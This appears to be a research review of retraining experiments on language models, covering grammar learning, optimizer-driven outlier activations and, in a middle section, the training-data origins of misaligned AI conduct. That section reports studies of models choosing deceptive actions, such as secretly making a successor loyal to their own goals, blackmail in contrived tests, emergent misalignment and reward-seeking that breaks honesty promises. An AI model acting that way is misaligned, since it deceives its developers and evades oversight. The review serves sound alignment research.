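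Some transformers were trained on the full corpus and others on a version without these instances, topped up to the same number of tokens. Results were averaged over three seeds. The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each phrase came with four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with the article, adjective or number missing. A model got an item right only if it scored the correct phrase above all four.

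Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and models trained without the construction got 47%. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, so 47% is well above chance. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin flips in a row, but the four comparisons aren't independent because they all involve the same correct phrase. Simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it scored 0%, even when trained on the full corpus.

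Deleting sentences also changes how common individual words are, and a model gives rarer words a lower probability whether or not it knows the construction. The researchers therefore scored each phrase relative to the frequency of its words:

score(C) = (1 ÷ length of C) × log[p(C | preceding words) ÷ u(C)]

C is the phrase, p(C) is the language model's probability for it, and u(C) is its probability based only on how often each token occurs in the same training text. If a deletion makes a word rarer, p(C) and u(C) both fall, so the score changes much less than p(C) does.

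The researchers also replaced the 2,448 instances with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this pattern scored 37% on an equivalent test of it. Even after seeing the pattern thousands of times, they learned it less well than other models learned the real construction without seeing it at all. Something else in English must therefore help models learn the real construction.

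### Missed instances and lost text

If the search missed many instances, the 47% could come from those, a problem called leakage. In a final hand check, the search found 17 of 18 instances, which suggests that it missed about 140 in the whole corpus. To be cautious, Misra and Mahowald assumed that it had missed 300, and they planted 300 scrambled phrases in the full corpus in place of real ones. If 300 instances were enough to teach a construction, the models should have got better at the scrambled one, but their scores hardly changed. This control is useful but imperfect, because 300 real phrases might teach a model more than 300 scrambled ones do. Scrambled phrases are harder to learn even when there are 2,448 of them.

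To find the indirect evidence, the researchers removed other constructions along with the original one:

| Also removed | Example | Instances | Further effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word order after "the" and similar words | "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and so on with a plural | "a few days" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Plural amounts treated as singular | "six months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
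| Text in which an adjective follows "a", until numbers follow "a" equally often | "a beautiful day" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random other text | – | 571,874 | Small |

"A few days" also has "a" with a plural noun, and "six months is" also treats a plural as one amount. Removing phrases like these made new examples of the original construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the phrases with "the", which look more similar to the construction, made almost no difference.

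The last row of the table controls for lost data. Topping up a corpus with repeated text restores the number of tokens but not the variety. Models that lost a large random portion of the text still did almost as well as models that lost only the 2,448 instances, so the drops in the other rows depend on which text was missing. Removing the related constructions also had much less effect when the original construction stayed in the training text, since models could then learn it directly.

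The researchers also divided the 2,448 direct examples into halves and trained models on each half separately. Models learned the construction better from the half with more varied adjectives or nouns, but variety in the numbers made little difference.

### How much survives the removal

Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the method to many parts of English grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They made 15 filtered versions of an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus. One filter removed sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb must agree with "sketch" rather than the nearer noun "lights". The remaining text still had phrases like "a sketch of lights" as objects, and simpler subjects with their verbs, so a model could in principle combine what it learned from each.

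The researchers deliberately made their filters too broad to reduce leakage. The filters removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of the corpus, so the researchers cut every version, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences. The amount of text still varied because some filters removed mostly long sentences, and one version had about 4% fewer tokens than the full corpus. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with five seeds per version, making 160 models.

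Filtering had little effect on grammatical judgments in either architecture. The transformers were better at predicting ordinary text but no better at handling the missing constructions. Many kinds of sentence follow the same grammatical rule, so a model can learn the rule without the sentences that show it most directly. A model trained on the full text may therefore have learned from those sentences even if removing them lowers accuracy only slightly.

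Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, rewrote sentences instead of deleting them. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". They split every noun phrase with several modifiers into versions with one modifier each, so the training text could contain "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never both modifiers together. They trained models of three sizes on 100 million tokens, with five seeds per size. From smallest to largest, the models preferred the normal order in 76%, 73% and 70% of 150 pairs, where chance is 50%.

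They also looked for evidence that the rewriting had missed. Phrases like "those two were very fast", in which the number acts as a noun, could have taught the models to put "those" first, but the training text contained none. Numbers sometimes followed a noun, as in "step 5", and so did adjectives, but words like "those" never did. This could have helped the models learn that "those" comes early. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the preference for putting "those" first was strong with numbers but weak with adjectives.

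Other removals have done much more damage. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, filtered corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens for four grammatical phenomena. One was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". With the largest corpus, filtering lowered accuracy on these words from 86% to 54%. With the two largest corpora, filtering pushed accuracy to chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The result for one of the three, a rule about word order in questions, is weak evidence because even the model trained on all 5.6 billion tokens scored only 59%. Models still learned the fourth, the difference between "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", perhaps because the filter missed some instances.

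These results come from one seed, but an effect of 32 percentage points is hard to attribute to the seed alone. They probably disagree with those of Patil and colleagues in large part because the filters were broader. Patil and colleagues removed words like "ever" from one setting at a time, such as after "only", and left them in others, while Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove every sentence that showed the phenomenon. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose phenomena that seemed to depend on specific examples.

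Other evidence also suggests that indirect learning has limits. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba and colleagues, 2024) added sentences with invented words to the training text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned how to use the words from direct examples but did not generalise from indirect ones. Where indirect learning does work, it can depend on a small part of the corpus. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions, which estimate a sentence's effect without retraining, to choose 60,000 indirect sentences for each of 15 phenomena. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than removing similar random sentences.

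### Learning what not to say

Most of these experiments test what allows a model to accept a construction. Learners must also work out which sentences to avoid. English speakers say "Dad boiled some water" but not "Tom laughed me". Young children make mistakes like the second and later stop, although adults seldom correct them.

Linguists have two main explanations for how children learn not to say "Tom laughed me". According to preemption, children hear "Tom made me laugh" in situations where "Tom laughed me" would have meant the same, and conclude that people don't say the second. According to entrenchment, every use of "laugh", including "He laughed", counts against the mistake. The two are hard to separate in studies of people, because a child who hears "made me laugh" more often also hears "laugh" more often.

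In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) separated preemption from entrenchment by retraining. Their corpus of about 5 million utterances from conversations between children and caregivers contained 99 sentences of the "made me laugh" type. They removed these from one version of the corpus and 99 other uses of "laugh" from another, so both versions lost the same number of uses of the verb. They did the same for five more verbs, with five seeds for each version.

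Preemption predicts that models trained without "made me laugh" should assign a higher probability to "Tom laughed me". For most of the verbs, the probability fell instead. Training on "made me laugh" seems to have made the mistake more likely, probably because verbs like "boil" occur in both patterns. When the researchers removed the "made me laugh" pattern for all verbs, 7,452 uses in total, the results moved in the direction that preemption predicts, but the effects were generally weak. Some single-verb removals were tiny, with only 15 sentences for "smile", so the differences between verbs deserve less weight than the overall result.

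The researchers scored only the incorrect sentence, "Tom laughed me", rather than how strongly each model preferred "Tom made me laugh" to it. Deleting sentences like "Tom made me laugh" makes a model worse at predicting them, so the preference would shrink even if the probability of "Tom laughed me" stayed the same, and the result would look like preemption.

### Rewriting the whole corpus

Researchers can also change a feature that occurs in nearly every sentence. Function words such as "the", "of" and "has" do grammatical work and carry little meaning of their own. In a survey of 186 languages, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, found that these words are few but very frequent, go with particular kinds of phrase, and usually stand at the edge of a phrase. To see which of these properties help a learner, they trained models on natural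 English and six altered versions, with three seeds each:

| Training text | Accuracy on grammar tests |
|---|---|
| Natural English | 72.7% |
| One function word per grammatical category, five in all | 70.9% |
| Ten invented words for each function word | 69.7% |
| Function words moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7% |
| Each function word determined by the word after it | 67.4% |
| Function words shuffled at random | 67.0% |
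| No function words | 60.7% |

Breaking the link between function words and phrase types did more harm than changing the number or position of function words. The version with five function words was not reliably worse than natural English.

The researchers altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text, which can change what a test measures. Without function words, accuracy on irregular verb forms fell from 89.7% to 59.1%. One likely reason is that deleting "has" turns "Anna has broken it" into "Anna broken it". A form wrong in natural English then becomes normal in the altered language, so a low score on these tests doesn't mean that the model failed to learn. In contrast, with five function words, accuracy on one group of tests rose by 6.6 points because the altered sentences were simpler.

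Altered text also creates a problem for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built from natural English would split invented words into many small pieces, which could make the text harder to learn for reasons unrelated to grammar. Yang and colleagues therefore built a new tokenizer for each version of the text. This avoids the splitting, but differences in scores could then come partly from the tokenizers.

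Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, kept one tokenizer for all models and built it from equal samples of every corpus. When people read or hear sentences, a language model's activity on the same sentences partly predicts their brain activity. Models trained on computer code can do this too, so the structure that code shares with language might be enough. Parra trained 25 small models, five on simple English stories and five each on Python, C, assembly and machine code. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured brain activity:

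| Brain data | Untrained networks | Code (average) | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading passages (Pereira-243) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| People reading single sentences (Tuckute2024) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| People listening to stories (Blank2014) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes in patients reading word by word (Fedorenko2016) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Training on stories gave clearly higher scores than training on code in two of the four sets. The code models did about as well as untrained networks, so their positive scores are not evidence that they learned anything useful from code.

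The corpora differed in size as well as type of text. Training lasted equally long for each, so models went through the Python files 6.8 times, the stories 1.2 times and the assembly code 0.35 times. The C models, which went through their corpus once, are the fairest comparison with the story models. They scored 0.079 on the first set of brain data, against 0.122 for the story models. When Parra trained models on stories with shuffled word order, their scores did not fall detectably, so the benefit of stories may come largely from which words occur together rather than from grammar.

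### When more examples appear to do harm

Counting how often something occurs in existing corpora and comparing the counts with what models have learned takes less computation than retraining. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, showed how this comparison can mislead. They used artificial languages, each generated by a simple machine that follows fixed probabilities as it moves between states and produces a symbol at each move. The researchers therefore knew the correct probability of every next symbol and could measure a model's error exactly.

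The danger is that machines which rarely produce a symbol may differ from the others in additional ways. Suppose there are two machines, equally common overall, and models make these errors on a symbol (the numbers are invented):

| Machine | Error after 50 examples | Error after 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hard to learn | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 200 reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.05 for the easy machine and from 0.80 to 0.50 for the hard one. But if 90% of the corpora with 50 examples come from the easy machine and 90% of those with 200 come from the hard one, the average error rises from 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17 to 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.455, so more examples appear to make learning worse. If researchers instead set the number of examples themselves and use each machine for half the corpora of each size,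 the average error falls from 0.45 to 0.275.

In general, with N examples, the two averages are:

- from existing corpora: sum over machines of P(machine | N) × error(machine, N)
- after setting N: sum over machines of P(machine) × error(machine, N)

Only the first gives extra weight to machines that tend to produce N examples on their own.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues generated 952 random machines with 50 states each. When the machines produced corpora freely, the error on a symbol rose with the number of examples, peaked at about 250 and then fell. The researchers then set the number of examples directly for 97 of the machines. Generating corpora until one had the right count would have taken far too long, so they devised a method that adjusts the probabilities at each step according to how many occurrences the corpus still needs. With the count set directly, the error fell as examples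 increased, even at low counts. The initial rise had appeared because the machines that naturally produced few examples were easier to learn.

Counts from natural text carry the same risk, since rare constructions may also be simpler than common ones or have more related constructions elsewhere in the language. Deleting or adding examples avoids this bias. However, researchers have to find instances in English with a search that may miss some, whereas they can count a symbol in an artificial language exactly.

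## Tracing harmful or unwanted behaviour to its training data

Researchers can study a language model's unwanted behaviour the same way they study its grammar, by changing the training text, retraining and testing again. Knowing which text to change is harder for unwanted behaviour. A search pattern can find nearly every phrase like "a beautiful five days" in a corpus, but nobody knows in advance which documents might teach a model to deceive its users.

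Training also has several stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the data, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Midtraining continues this with a smaller amount of better or more specialised text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. An unwanted behaviour could come from any of these stages, and a later stage could hide or undo what the model learned earlier.

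### Removing hazardous knowledge

Knowledge is easier to trace to training data than behaviour is, because a model is unlikely to know an obscure technical fact that appears nowhere in its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering that text could keep models from learning biology that might help someone cause serious harm. They focused on models with public weights, because anyone can train such a model further and remove its safeguards.

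The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. This removed about 8% of documents from pretraining and 9% from the final stage. In a less strict version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored roughly half of them. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

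The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted topics. When they rated each possible answer separately, with the alternatives left out of the prompt, they did no better than guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably drop. They could still use facts about the filtered topics to answer questions if the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

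Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where random guessing would give 25%. To measure ignorance more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps. Models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed recovered it far sooner. In some of these, the suppression failed even after further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the material, rather than having learned it without it appearing in their answers.

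### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

A model's behaviour may depend on how its training data describes other AI systems. Web text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. If a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, the model may continue the way such texts usually do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Misaligned actions here are those that go against the developers' intentions, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

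They tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The baseline was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, with a new round of midtraining. Another model was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The last two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faced a dilemma. The AI made the aligned choice in one model's documents and the misaligned choice in the other's.

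The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published material on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered dilemmas like those in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. No documents covered the 1,503 scenarios based on textbooks, so these showed whether any effect spread to new situations. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

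| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Both models were trained on the same amount of synthetic text about similar dilemmas, so extra text or familiarity with the dilemmas cannot explain the gap of 42 percentage points between them. The main difference was what the AI in the documents chose to do. The gap was almost as large on the textbook scenarios, so the models had not just memorised answers to particular dilemmas.

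The two baselines are harder to interpret. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that did not understand the scenarios would score about 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it doesn't show a strong leaning either way. The filtered model's 31% suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models behave worse, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text along with the stories about evil machines. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other text. A model trained with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed would be a closer control. Removing only the unfavourable text would show whether its tone matters.

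Each condition had one run, which took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Five runs of each condition would have taken about 400,000 processor-hours in total. The published error bars cover different wordings of the prompt but not different random seeds. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to the seed. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, especially as it disappeared on the textbook scenarios.

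### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The pretraining text still had an effect. The model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

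After post-training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, although it had done worse before. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Each condition was run only once, so the reversal could also be chance. Until someone repeats the experiment, a harmful effect in a model that has only been pretrained is weak evidence about the finished assistant.

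Some models received the aligned documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, they chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen aligned documents throughout. Researchers can therefore start with an existing model and add the documents late, which takes much less compute. The result does not establish that the original conduct came from late text, only that such text can change it.

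### Insecure code and its two controls

Post-training can also create unwanted behaviour, sometimes from data that seems to have little to do with it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished language models, or trained them further, on a small dataset in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

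Further training of any kind might have weakened the models' earlier safety training, and training on code might also have left them poorly prepared for ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues therefore trained other models on secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that these models did not become broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning alone, even on code, was not enough to explain the result.

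Another control kept the insecure code but presented it as something users needed for teaching. This did not produce broad misbehaviour either, so security flaws in the training text are not enough by themselves to cause it. Plausibly, a model learns to act as an assistant that harms people when it is trained to slip flaws into users' code, but not when it is trained to supply flawed code for a class.

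The controls are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it. The educational model might instead have learned to misbehave only when a request mentions teaching, which ordinary test questions would not reveal. Testing it on unrelated questions with a teaching context would help distinguish the two explanations.

Inoculation prompting, a later technique, uses the same principle. During training, the prompt asks for the bad behaviour or describes it as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to repeat it in other situations. Tice and colleagues count it among the best current defences against emergent misalignment. The aligned documents they added in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a model can do well on scenarios about AI conduct and still become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

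### Adding text and removing it

These experiments used different kinds of change, which affects what they show about deployed models. If adding text produces a behaviour, that text can cause it, at least in that training recipe. But similar text may not have caused the behaviour in a deployed model, which may have seen less of it or learned the behaviour from something else. Few real corpora contain thousands of documents about each dilemma in a test. To trace a particular model's behaviour, researchers would need to remove the suspect text from that model's own recipe and train again.

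Finding a change to the training data that reduces a behaviour does not identify the behaviour's cause. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points by adding documents about aligned AI, but this does not mean that a shortage of such documents had caused those choices. The new documents may have outweighed the influence of quite different text. They also trained a model with these documents added and natural text about AI filtered out, and it did about as well as the model with only the documents added. Filtering made a large difference without the added documents but almost none with them, so the effect of web text about AI depends on what else is in the training data.

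Removal can also mislead in the other direction, because a behaviour may survive the removal of data that supports it if other parts of the data support it too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training that uses example conversations. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through SFT but no later training. It had three unwanted traits: expressing negative emotions, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

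Another model, called the teacher, had written the answers in the example conversations. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different teacher removed the date confusion and the blackmail. Dropping the same prompts from the data did not remove either trait. A researcher who had only tried dropping them might have concluded that they were irrelevant.

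One possible reason is that the remaining answers contain mild traces of the trait that a filter misses. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a teacher model's traits from apparently unrelated text if both started from the same weights. The replacement answers might also have worked by training the model in the opposite habit, in which case the original answers to those prompts need not have been the source. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples carry the traits after filtering.

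O'Brien and colleagues had more success with removal because they were targeting facts. A model cannot easily work out a missing technical detail from the rest of its training text, but it can pick up a habit of deception or blackmail from many kinds of example. Adding text did not help. When they trained models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous material, scores on the knowledge test often rose. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

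### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Some unwanted habits may come from how a model's answers are scored rather than from the text it is trained on. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task or to work out what the grader scores highly.

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, since people often confuse the two. Reward-hacking is getting a high score through actions the designers did not intend, as when a simulated racing boat spins in circles. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what would score well and acting on it. The boat is not a reward-seeker because it has no concept of a reward. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is a reward-seeker, even though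 it behaves as intended.

Such a model looks the same as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. The researchers then measured

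gap = rate(grader wants the behaviour, leadership does not) − rate(leadership wants it, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because models tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

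Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an early and a late checkpoint of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
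|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies in each row started from identical weights and differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the comparison shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

The comparison between the rows is much less controlled. The late checkpoint had received more RL training, but it had also become more capable, been trained on more tasks and perhaps learned more about how developers train and test models. Any of these could have increased the gap, as could a flaw in the graders that a different RL run might not have. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train several new copies of the early checkpoint for equally long, with different tasks or better graders. There was also only one run, so the change could be partly specific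 to its seed.

Højmark and colleagues ruled out the possibility that later checkpoints simply respond more to any synthetic documents. They ran 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, but the results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership or another authority.

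They also compared the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version. This is more direct evidence that reward-hacking is a cause, though a fairer control would have had the same amount of extra RL on tasks it could not cheat on.

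RL doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the increase. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for us to tell from these two results which part of o3's training caused the increase.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

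*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a training run divides 1,000 updates equally among its tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 100 updates of practice if there are 10 tasks, but only 10 if there are 100. A habit of trying to work out what the grader rewards could benefit from all 1,000 updates in both cases, if practice on one task carries over fully to the others.

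The toy model builds on an equation that biologists use for competing types in a population. In its simplest form, if p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, then

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with reward-seeking − average reward without it)

Reward-seeking spreads if it scores better than task-specific tricks from the start, or if the model improves at it faster. When there are more tasks, each one also strengthens reward-seeking on the others. In simulations, reward-seeking could take over even if it started out rarer, provided there were enough different tasks. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. A greater variety of tasks might not favour reward-seeking if it mostly depends on knowing the quirks of one grader.

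Measurements from real training runs could replace some of these assumptions. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. They hope it will give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

To test the prediction directly, researchers could train copies of one checkpoint on 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks, with the same total number of updates. Each copy should get its own random selection from one pool of tasks, so that the larger sets are not also harder or easier to cheat on. Researchers could then use the contrasting documents to measure reward-seeking in every copy. Copies trained on more tasks would practise each one less and might end up less skilled, so it would also be worth comparing copies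 that had reached the same average score.

Reward-seeking may be too rare at the start for small experiments to detect any growth. *Physics of RL* suggests first fine-tuning the models to seek reward more often, then checking whether they need less of this fine-tuning when they train on more tasks.

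## Changing the optimizer or architecture: outlier activations and attention sinks

Some properties of a trained network depend more on its optimizer and architecture than on its data or task. Transformers have several odd properties of this kind, which usually appear together, and researchers have used retraining to separate them.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and each place in the list a coordinate or dimension. The oddities are:

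- Outlier dimensions: a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, for nearly every token and whatever the text.
- Massive activations: even more extreme values, in a few coordinates of only a few tokens, usually including the first.
- Attention sinks: tokens, again usually the first, that draw a large share of attention although they carry little information.

Outlier activations matter in practice because developers save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. One enormous value stretches the range those bits have to cover, which leaves less precision for the ordinary values.

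### Why no coordinate should be special

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why the large values fall on particular coordinates at all. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by multiplying by matrices of weights. Suppose that x is a token's list of numbers, W is a matrix that reads it, and R is a rotation, which replaces every coordinate with a mixture of the old ones. Rotating the list and adjusting the matrix to match gives

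(WRᵀ)(Rx) = W(RᵀR)x = Wx

because Rᵀ undoes R. If someone adjusts all the other matrices in the same way, the network computes exactly the same outputs with completely different coordinates. Nothing in these calculations favours one set of axes over another. A feature should therefore spread across all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, d was 1,280, so each coordinate should have held about 3%.

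They measured departures from this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell curve, the pattern the researchers expected if the axes were arbitrary. In a list of d numbers where one value is far larger than all the others, the kurtosis is close to d.

Their model had 200 million weights, and 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer contained outliers. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured it along randomly rotated axes, so something in the architecture or the training had made the original axes special.

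### Three suspects

One possible cause of the outliers was layer normalization, which keeps each token's activations within a reasonable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so it treats the coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a simpler version that skips the subtraction and uses one scale for all coordinates. The model predicted text equally well, but the outliers remained and were perhaps slightly stronger.

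Another possible cause was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so training might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as the original, which would be surprising if limited precision made separate coordinates necessary.

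In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream fell to about 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared along the axes that the layers used for their own calculations. The model with different rotations showed only a slight trace of them. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights and become large only when many layers share those axes.

That left the Adam optimizer, which Elhage and colleagues considered the most likely cause. They had reached this conclusion by elimination, so they could not rule out a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

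### Why Adam depends on the axes

SGD moves the weights w by a multiple of the gradient g, which is the list of slopes. If someone rotates the axes, the new position is

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

Rotating the axes only rotates the position that SGD reaches. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that SGD follows the same path whatever the axes.

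Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slopes. Suppose two weights have slopes of 3 and 1. SGD changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both equally. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move straight along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes, and Adam usually works better with the standard ones. When Maes and colleagues applied a random rotation to all the weights, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 language model and by 96% for a small vision transformer.

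The direct test of Adam's role is to train the same model with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, did this with GPT-2-style models of 130 million weights. They also invented OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix Q, works out Adam's step along the new axes, and rotates the step back. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, and lower is better:

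| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (averaging recent gradients) | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

SGD learns slowly on this task, so its runs lasted eight times as long as the others. The model trained without momentum was also much worse at predicting text and might have lacked outliers because it had learned less. That cannot explain why the model trained with momentum lacked them, since it predicted text better than the Adam model. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compares the optimizers without the difference in training time, using a small image classifier. SGD learned as fast as Adam there and still produced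 lower kurtosis, though the outliers were much milder than in language models.

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the best controlled, because the two optimizers differ only in the axes they use and the runs were equally long. But OrthoAdam's effect depended on the normalization. The models in the table used one scale for all coordinates. With a separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis was higher under OrthoAdam (381) than under Adam (230).

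Elhage and colleagues removed layer normalization's separate scales but kept Adam, and the outliers survived. The scales are therefore not necessary for outliers, but they can still contribute to them. In Kaul and colleagues' models, restoring the scales was enough to bring outliers back after OrthoAdam had removed them. Each combination had only one run, so the gap between 230 and 381 may not mean much, but the gap between 3 and 381 is too large to be explained by the random seed.

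### Attention that has to go somewhere

Attention sinks have a different explanation, which starts from the softmax that turns relevance scores s into shares of attention:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum over all available tokens of exp(sⱼ)

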